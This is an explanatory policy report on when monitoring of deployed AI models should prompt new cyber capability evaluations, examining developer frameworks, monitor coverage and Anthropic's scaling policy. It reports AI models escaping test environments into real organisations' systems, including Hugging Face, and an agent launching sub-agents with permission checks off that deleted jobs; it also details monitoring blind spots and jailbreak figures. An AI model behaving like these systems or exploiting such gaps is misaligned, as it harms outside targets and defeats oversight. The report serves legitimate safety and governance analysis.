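# When monitoring of AI models in use should prompt a new cyber capability evaluation

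## What is a re-evaluation trigger, and why might a model need testing again after release?

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges an AI developer to assess a model's abilities again. Frontier AI companies test new models before release for skills that could do great harm, including breaking into computer systems. After release, many more people work with the model, some with better equipment and more patience than the testers had, so the earlier result can become outdated.

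### Frameworks, evaluations and thresholds

The tests are part of a frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out which abilities would be dangerous, how it will look for them and what protections it will add if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies with a published framework. The earliest framework dates from September 2023.

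Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that, under the framework, calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. Critical means that a model could open routes without precedent, and there the safeguards must exist during development as well. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.)

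A cyber capability evaluation provides evidence of whether a model is above or below a threshold. Simpler tests give the model a narrow task, such as exploiting a weakness planted in a program. Harder ones use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must get from an initial foothold to a final target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses both. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty and a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and completed the whole intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts.

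Deciding whether such scores meet a threshold takes judgement, because the scores measure particular tasks and the thresholds are mostly described in words. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes how the company first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, then concluded that it did after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. No single benchmark result corresponds to that conclusion. OpenAI explains it to mean that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

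A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because either the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in its log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, goes further and treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Most of the case for testing a model again after release rests on this possibility that the first evaluation underestimated its abilities.

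### How ability in use can outgrow the test result

A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, can stay the same while people get the model to do more and more. Drift is the growing gap between what a developer measured before release and what the model does in use.

The best-measured cause is the amount of computing a user lets the model spend on a task. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and evaluators usually cap the number. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the length of cyber task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models at the current frontier, the same change increased it from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model that AISI tested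 finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have correctly reported that none could finish it within that limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the model had used between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. The average run at the higher cap cost about $10, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates, and the effect may be weaker outside fields like hacking and coding,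 where a model can check its own work.

Users can also try again when a model fails. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports that none of thirty agents from one model family could solve some ordinary programming problems. Repetition helps mainly with tasks a model can already do occasionally, and a short evaluation often can't distinguish these from tasks it cannot do at all.

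A model may also need testing again when its scaffold changes. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, tests and a way of breaking up the work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesise that rewriting the scaffold lets an unchanged model do more, up to some ceiling set by the weights. For example, an agent might write a script for isolating tests and then manage repairs that it previously couldn't check. They propose testing this by keeping the model fixed and varying only the scaffold, but they haven't run the experiment. They also argue that safety frameworks schedule reassessment around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. That is a bit too sweeping, since Microsoft's framework, according to METR's comparison, has a six-monthly check that covers progress in tooling. But the worry doesn't depend on the full hypothesis. AISI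 says that its results understate what models can do, because it uses a simple scaffold and a token cap. Attackers also write software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* mentions an exposed server on which Google's threat analysts found a framework for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside grading, gave one developer 25% for its explanation of how it factors later enhancements into its capability assessments. It added that the gains from such enhancements are greater with reasoning models, because using more computing power at the time of use often makes a model more capable.

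The user's skill also matters. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model failed on Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. A user with the skill to steer the model past that point would be using it on tasks the test never reached.

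Wider access doesn't change what a model can do, but it makes rare successes more likely to appear. If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, ten test runs will miss that success about 99% of the time, while ten thousand attempts by customers should produce about ten successes. Real use can be very large in scale. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), partners with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

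Developers sometimes loosen the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers vetted security professionals three tiers of access with fewer automated blocks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in these tiers on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The standard safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Help Net Security reports that 4 attempts succeeded in the lowest tier and 34 in the next. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%, about the same as in the second tier.

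A developer that tested the model without its safeguards already knew roughly what the model could do, so this kind of loosening need not make the earlier measurement wrong. But more people can now use those capabilities, so the developer needs to re-examine its argument that the remaining safeguards are enough.

Updates under the same product name differ from the other cases because the weights change while the name stays the same. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a cyber range in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With only ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a customer or regulator who relied on the name alone would not have known there were two versions to compare.

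### Misuse signals and capability signals

A developer can learn of drift from its telemetry, the records it collects about how its models behave and are used. These include logs, reviews of suspicious accounts, incident reports and flags from misuse classifiers, automated systems that score prompts, outputs or a model's internal activations for signs of prohibited use. The records contain two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse.

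A misuse signal is evidence that people are trying to use a model for harm, whether or not the model helps them. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by malicious cyber actors, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A capability signal is evidence that a model did something that its last evaluation suggested it could not do or could do only rarely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a likely example. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own stored transcripts. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and gained unauthorized access to a real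 organization's systems. The incidents happened in testing, not in customer use, and whether they fully count as a capability signal depends on what earlier results had led Anthropic to expect. But unlike a count of malicious prompts, they are evidence of what the models did to real targets.

A rise in attempted attacks is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has become better at hacking, because many other things can cause it. The product may have gained customers, a news story may have prompted people to try, or the developer may have made its classifier more sensitive. Attempts can also reveal little about what a model can do. In the Opus 5.5 trials, the log under standard safeguards would contain 50 blocked attempts and no successes, although the model completes about two-thirds of the same challenges when nothing stops it. A surge in attempts is still a good reason to check the safeguards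 and find out who is making the attempts and with what software.

One unexpected success can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that after an evaluation the testers are 99% confident that a model completes a certain intrusion only once in a thousand tries, and think there is a 1% chance that it does so once in ten. The next try succeeds. A success is a hundred times more likely if the rate is one in ten, so the testers should now regard the two rates as about equally probable.

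If the success came from ten thousand attempts, it would be no surprise, since the modest hypothesis predicts about ten successes in that many. Logs of successes will therefore mislead without a count of all attempts. Someone also has to establish that the success was real, that the target was as well defended as the one in the test, and that a human expert did not do the difficult part. A new evaluation can settle much of this under controlled conditions.

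### Three kinds of trigger, and what a complete one contains

Some triggers are scheduled dates. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft promises a first-line check of its covered models at least every six months. Scheduled dates are easy to verify, but they don't depend on what has happened since the last test, and frequent deadlines can lower the quality of evaluations. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

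Other triggers are tied to changes in the model or its equipment: more training compute, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or new tools. A lapsed version of Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase in "effective compute" as one such trigger. The developer knows about these changes because it makes them, but it may not notice when an attacker builds a better scaffold.

The remaining kind of trigger responds to evidence from use, and the rest of this report is about it. It can catch capabilities that users discover between scheduled tests. But it always comes late, because someone must already have done something surprising with the model, and it works only where the developer can see how the model is being used.

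To be binding, an evidence-based trigger must state seven things in its text. The checklist below was made for this comparison and does not come from any framework or statute. Later sections apply it to the companies' rules and to the law. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Part | What the text must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the developer looks for | Confirmed cases of the model breaking into a defended network without human steering |
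| Baseline | What the last evaluation and past use lead it to expect | No success in ten test runs, none in use since release |
| Threshold | How large a departure from the baseline sets off the duty | One confirmed case |
| Person responsible | Who decides that the condition holds and orders the test | A named safety officer |
| Deadline | How soon the decision and the result must follow | Decision in 3 days, result in 21 |
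| Test to be run | Which tasks, with what budget and scaffold | The same range, 20 runs of 100 million tokens, using the best scaffold seen in use |
| Consequence | What happens during the test and after each possible result | Tighter access meanwhile; stronger safeguards if the model succeeds |

The threshold in the third row, unlike a capability threshold, is the amount of evidence at which a developer must evaluate the model again. A sensible developer would set it well below the amount needed to conclude that the model has become dangerous.

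## What do developers monitor, and how much of their models' use can they see?

Developers monitor their customers mainly for misuse, and their own staff's agents, training runs and evaluations mainly for unauthorised actions. Both kinds of monitoring can reveal that a model has greater cyber capabilities than its last evaluation showed, but developers review only part of this activity, and some use leaves no record they can access.

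### From a customer's request to a threat report

In May 2025, Anthropic laid out a layered design that combines real-time classifiers, offline monitoring (review of stored conversations afterwards), access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. Its blocking classifiers first targeted biological weapons, and the company has since added real-time cyber safeguards to its most capable models. OpenAI describes similar layers for Astra, with refusals trained into the model, then classifiers, then offline detection and disruption of attackers.

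Suppose a customer asks a model to turn a known flaw in a company's mail server into a working exploit. A real-time classifier scores the exchange and may block it. In Fable 5, the generally available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the classifier instead passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card. Either way, the developer gets a flag on the customer's account, which is a sign of misuse but shows little about what the blocked model can do.

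If the classifier lets the request through, offline monitoring may still flag it later. Offline monitoring can take longer and use a stronger model, and it can connect requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI has given its monitors more context on high-risk users to help them make these connections. Offline monitoring is the first layer likely to produce evidence of the model's capabilities, because it covers work that the model finished.

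Human investigators then work out what the customer was doing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) show what information these investigations produce. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. They also scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for the model's capacity to help and the interface used, and up to 30 for the real or potential damage.

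The middle component comes closest to measuring capability. But it gives more points for programmatic access and coding agents than for a chat window, so a score can rise because attackers switched products, even if the model is the same.

The ATT&CK catalogue also has no entry for an AI that carries an attack from one stage to the next by itself. This gap matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold depends partly on how much a model can do unaided. The highest-scoring attacker in the study used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but stood out because the software around Claude let the model do most of the work alone. A developer who only counted techniques would have seen nothing unusual, so developers also need to record how far the model got between human instructions.

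Developers also restrict or ban accounts. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. In a 2025 espionage case, Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the activity, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Records of these actions include dates and reasons, which help to reconstruct a case, but the number of bans depends on how many investigators the company employs as well as on how much misuse occurs.

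Developers describe a few cases of misuse in public threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report shows that certain kinds of misuse occurred but not how often. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The finding therefore gives some reassurance about misuse but not about the models' underlying capabilities.

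### What Anthropic's internal monitors read

Anthropic's employees use its models heavily, often as agents that run code and operate other software. Two offline monitors built on Claude models read part of this traffic. The table gives their coverage as reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. "Extended thinking" is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

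| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
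| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds eventually reach the monitor that reads both prompt and output. Another automated stage removes false positives, and about 50 agent runs a week go to human reviewers.

The low rates matter most for rare events. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of transcripts and recognises a share *d* of the bad ones it reads, its chance of catching at least one of *n* bad transcripts is 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ. For example, if there are ten bad transcripts and the monitor recognises 80% of those it reads (an invented figure), it has an 89% chance of catching at least one when it reads 25% of the traffic. When it reads 0.2%, the chance is 1.6%, and there would have to be about 430 bad transcripts for the chance to reach 50%. A capability that appears only a few times would probably go unnoticed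 at that rate.

An outsider can't do this calculation for the real monitors, because it requires a detection rate as well as coverage, and the public figures that ai.rud.is reports don't include one. Anthropic does test its monitors, and its April 2026 account of its monitoring has a section on those tests. An employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the pipeline in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The company left the specific weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge what a month with few detections means.

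Some agents were not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

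Monitoring of evaluations was also limited, and this bears most directly on re-evaluation. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems happened in these evaluations. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in traffic of which the monitors covered 0.2%; Anthropic's August post gives no rate. A letter from US Representative Casar's office, citing Anthropic's reply, dates the earliest incident to April 2026 and says that it went undetected for about three months. The evidence was in Anthropic's stored transcripts all along, so the delay came from the review.

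Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the rates in the table are probably out of date. It also built a classifier for evaluations that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier covers higher-risk training environments. Developers could use these alerts directly as a trigger for a new capability evaluation, although a blocked attempt doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded.

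### OpenAI's token-level monitoring

OpenAI changed its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. Until then it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It had not monitored all training and use involving tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

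If a developer bases how closely it monitors a model on the model's last capability assessment, an assessment that is too low also reduces the chance of finding evidence against it. A trigger that relies on monitoring therefore needs some minimum coverage that doesn't depend on the model's current rating.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power. These investigators check the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

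OpenAI sets two separate 30-minute time limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes them as "required" to pause, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. Neither limit includes the time the system takes to detect the activity.

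The rule requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, the rule has also covered every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. If a set of evaluations keeps 1,000 chips busy running a model, monitoring them would take the equivalent of about 200 more. The estimate is relative only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, although Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" makes it sound like a share of the company's total computing power. Monitoring still takes a substantial amount of compute, which may explain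 why OpenAI limits the requirement to its more capable models.

A developer that checks every token in a defined set of runs catches more incidents. It also knows how many runs there were, so it can work out how often a model succeeded at something unexpected, which is useful for re-evaluation. However, the rules OpenAI published in August tie the alerts to pausing an activity and don't require a new capability evaluation after an alert.

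### Which cyber figures developers publish

OpenAI's clearest public figures on its cyber safeguards come from testing its models on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The figures cover only the models' own refusals, and the classifiers are an additional safeguard.

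They also show why a developer can't carry a baseline over from one model to the next. If a thousand such requests reached each model with no other safeguard in place, Sol would comply with 410 and Astra with 85. The developer would log almost four-fifths fewer harmful answers, even if attackers were just as active and the new model was far better at hacking.

OpenAI is less precise about false positives. It warns that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity, including work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity and tasks in which an agent runs for a long time. A flag from the misalignment monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews it, and through the API the task stops. But neither the August nor the September announcement gives a false-positive rate or the number of alerts. (False positives largely decide whether a numerical trigger is affordable, as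 a later section works out.)

The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are only some of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity that year. They were selected because Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques used. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

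The data on techniques support part of that reading. Account discovery, which usually means an attacker is already inside a network, became 8.9% more common, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. Attackers therefore seem to have shifted towards live operations. But the study pools a year of activity across Claude models, so it can't show whether any one model was doing more than its evaluation had suggested. That would require a breakdown by model, with the number of attempts for each.

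A regular count of cyber misuse cases, split by how the company found each one, would help readers see whether a rise came from one improved classifier or appeared across all detection methods at once. Anthropic already publishes such counts for child sexual abuse material. For January to June 2026, it lists 12,614 reports from matching files against known images, 2,018 from a classifier for new material and 193 of other kinds. Anthropic has also said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

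### Where visibility ends

What developers can see depends partly on how long they keep data. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it can't later connect their requests or recheck them with a better classifier. The company is ending this for its most capable models. A commenter on lebovic's forum post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, which links to the new policy, quotes the policy as requiring 30-day retention for all Mythos-class traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks in which someone used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, and it could catch them only by looking across many requests over time.

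Anthropic deletes raw traffic after thirty days but issues Risk Reports every three to six months, so by the time it writes a report, it will have deleted most of the traffic from the period the report covers. A developer that wants to compare this month's use with use in the weeks after release has to save counts and scores before it deletes the traffic.

Customers also reach models through other companies' clouds. The quoted policy covers "both first- and third-party surfaces", so it includes this use of Anthropic's strongest models. For other models, what the developer sees depends on its agreement with the cloud provider.

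Vetted users are the most difficult case for monitoring. Anthropic's vetted partners run Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and ai.rud.is notes that the model has the same weights as Fable 5. Ordinary Fable traffic should therefore contain many signs of misuse but little evidence of what the model can do. That evidence should be easier to find in the partners' traffic, where the model's full capabilities are available and few users are malicious.

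A developer looking for drift should therefore watch the vetted group most closely. The developer may have the transcripts, but when partners use their own scaffolds and test environments, it can't directly see what happened on the target systems. Anthropic has asked outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity. It has also asked them to alert a person and end any run that goes outside its permitted scope. The company is preparing similar practices for Mythos 5 partners. It would also help to require partners to report surprising successes, including those that stayed within scope.

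A developer can also lose sight of traffic by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so the record showed none. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. That model flagged 62 transcripts from outside authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A cyber classifier could fail in the same way, so a count of zero flags is informative only if the developer has confirmed that the classifier and its log were working.

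Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer sees none of that use unless users choose to share it. It has no logs, accounts or classifier flags for copies on other people's machines, so it can't count attempts. It has to rely on victims, security companies and outside researchers, who may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. OpenAI writes in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay concentrated in a few leading American labs for long. As it spreads to open models, an evidence-based trigger for new evaluations will have to accept outside reports.

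## What prompts a new cyber assessment under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and who decides?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic tests for cyber capabilities, but the current policy's triggers don't require it to, and nothing that happens while a model is in use obliges the company to test those capabilities again. Earlier versions had firmer general rules about when to test models, and Anthropic loosened them in stages, usually with a published reason.

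### How the triggers changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and eight more by July 2026. The first called for new evaluations every three months. Anthropic missed that deadline by three days, counted the delay as a shortfall and disclosed it, while acknowledging that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. It judged the risk to be minimal, which is probably right for three days. The episode shows the main advantage of a fixed interval, which is that a company can recognize and report a delay even when the interval is ambiguously defined.

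Version 2.0, from October 2024, dropped the three-month interval. Instead, Anthropic would run a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, meaning improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to the change log attached to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month cadence had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

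The compute condition was useful because it would have made assessments more frequent if progress sped up, which a fixed schedule would not do. Anthropic uses ninefold growth per year to illustrate normal progress. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would usually have come first. If progress ran twice as fast, which Anthropic equates with 81-fold growth per year, the fourfold increase would take less than four months and would have prompted an assessment sooner.

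Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more freedom over its tests. The first version had prescribed some evaluations in advance, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The buffer had also proved impractical. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and it acknowledged that its techniques couldn't confidently make such predictions.

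Some triggers in version 2 did depend on evidence, but only on the company's own findings. If a model reached a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its work on safeguards. If a model needed the stronger protections called ASL-3, a follow-up assessment had to confirm that it did not need still more, according to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. From March 2025, the company also promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A similar rule could have required a new cyber evaluation after a surprising intrusion by a released model.

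Version 3.0 rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the protections in place and the overall risk. It also promises separate "off-cycle" analyses of individual models in certain circumstances.

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company therefore separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists among the company's own commitments keeping at least ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training when it could not be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic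 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

This is a serious argument against pausing, since a company that stops may lose customers and influence. It is much weaker against a duty to test, because the model can stay on sale during a cyber evaluation, though the evaluation does take staff and computing power.

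Anthropic also gives a reason that does apply to testing, which is that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That's fair, and AISI's results on token budgets show how quickly a fixed test can become too easy or too short. But a policy can say when to test without saying which tests to run. Version 2 did this when it tied a comprehensive assessment to fourfold growth in compute and left the choice of evaluations open.

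Four smaller revisions followed within five months. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research after readers found the wording unclear. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. According to the change log, version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". The log does not include a reason for this change.

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Among other changes, it lets a Risk Report describe the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be thorough without having to add very recent developments at short notice. Version 3.4 seems to have still been current in mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page on 12 November was the August Risk Report.

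### Where cyber fits in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of the policy has a table of four thresholds. The first is reached when AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, where the model would replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

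There is no row for cyber, and the word "cyber" does not appear anywhere in the 21-page document.

Version 2 of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation that might call for stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had not yet set a threshold, a level of hacking ability at which its obligations would change. Version 3.4 doesn't list cyber operations at all.

Anthropic does not explain this omission in the change log, but the introduction to version 3.4 suggests a possible reason. The company wants to limit the policy to the catastrophic risks it "prioritize[s] most", which it describes as something like existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It may think that cyberattacks mostly fall short of this, or that they matter mainly as a means to one of the listed dangers. For instance, a model that can break into computers has more ways to commit sabotage.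 Cyber evidence can be included in a Risk Report in this way, and Anthropic's August 2026 report discussed the incidents in which its models entered outside systems.

The off-cycle analyses are the nearest thing in version 3.4 to a re-evaluation trigger. Anthropic must publish one in two circumstances:

- It publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose chemical and biological, misalignment or automated-research risks it has already analysed in public.
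- It determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

Suppose Anthropic releases a model in August after a reassuring cyber evaluation. In October, a customer builds a better scaffold, and the model starts breaking into well-defended networks without human steering. The first condition doesn't apply because Anthropic hasn't deployed a new model. The second applies only if the model is also in internal use and Anthropic decides that its new skill significantly raises the risk of misalignment or automated research. The customer's results might therefore not require a new analysis, even if they are very strong evidence of drift.

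It is less clear whether the first condition covers a new model that has improved mainly at hacking. The phrase "significantly more capable" isn't restricted to particular skills, so Anthropic might decide that it does. Anthropic would then have to publish an analysis of the model's "relevant risks". The policy doesn't specify any test, so the analysis could rest on evaluations Anthropic had already done.

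Version 3.4 includes no commitment to reassess cyber capabilities on new evidence, although a few other passages deal with new evidence. Under the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to use threat intelligence and bug bounties for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". This commits Anthropic to learning from use, but it concerns whether attackers can get past the safeguards, and it appears in the row on chemical and biological weapons. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also revisit certain decisions to use models internally, for models deployed between reports, and consider whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of "any noteworthy new information". Each report must also outline plans for continuing to monitor the relevant risks, but Anthropic can decide what the plans contain.

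Anthropic reports its cyber evaluations mainly in system cards, which it publishes with new models, so they contain little about what users later manage to do with the same weights. A change in access can also lead the company to test, as when it ran the Opus 5.5 trials while extending its program for vetted security professionals. A Risk Report can cover cyber as well, because the four listed dangers are only the minimum it must cover.

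The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, deals more with protections than with measuring capability. Anthropic says these goals "are not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had completed one of them, an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. That could indirectly help with re-evaluation.

Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that this document is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of the RSP that it will use separate documents where the law requires more than the RSP covers. The lack of a cyber trigger in the RSP therefore doesn't determine Anthropic's obligations to regulators.

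### Who decides, and who only hears about it

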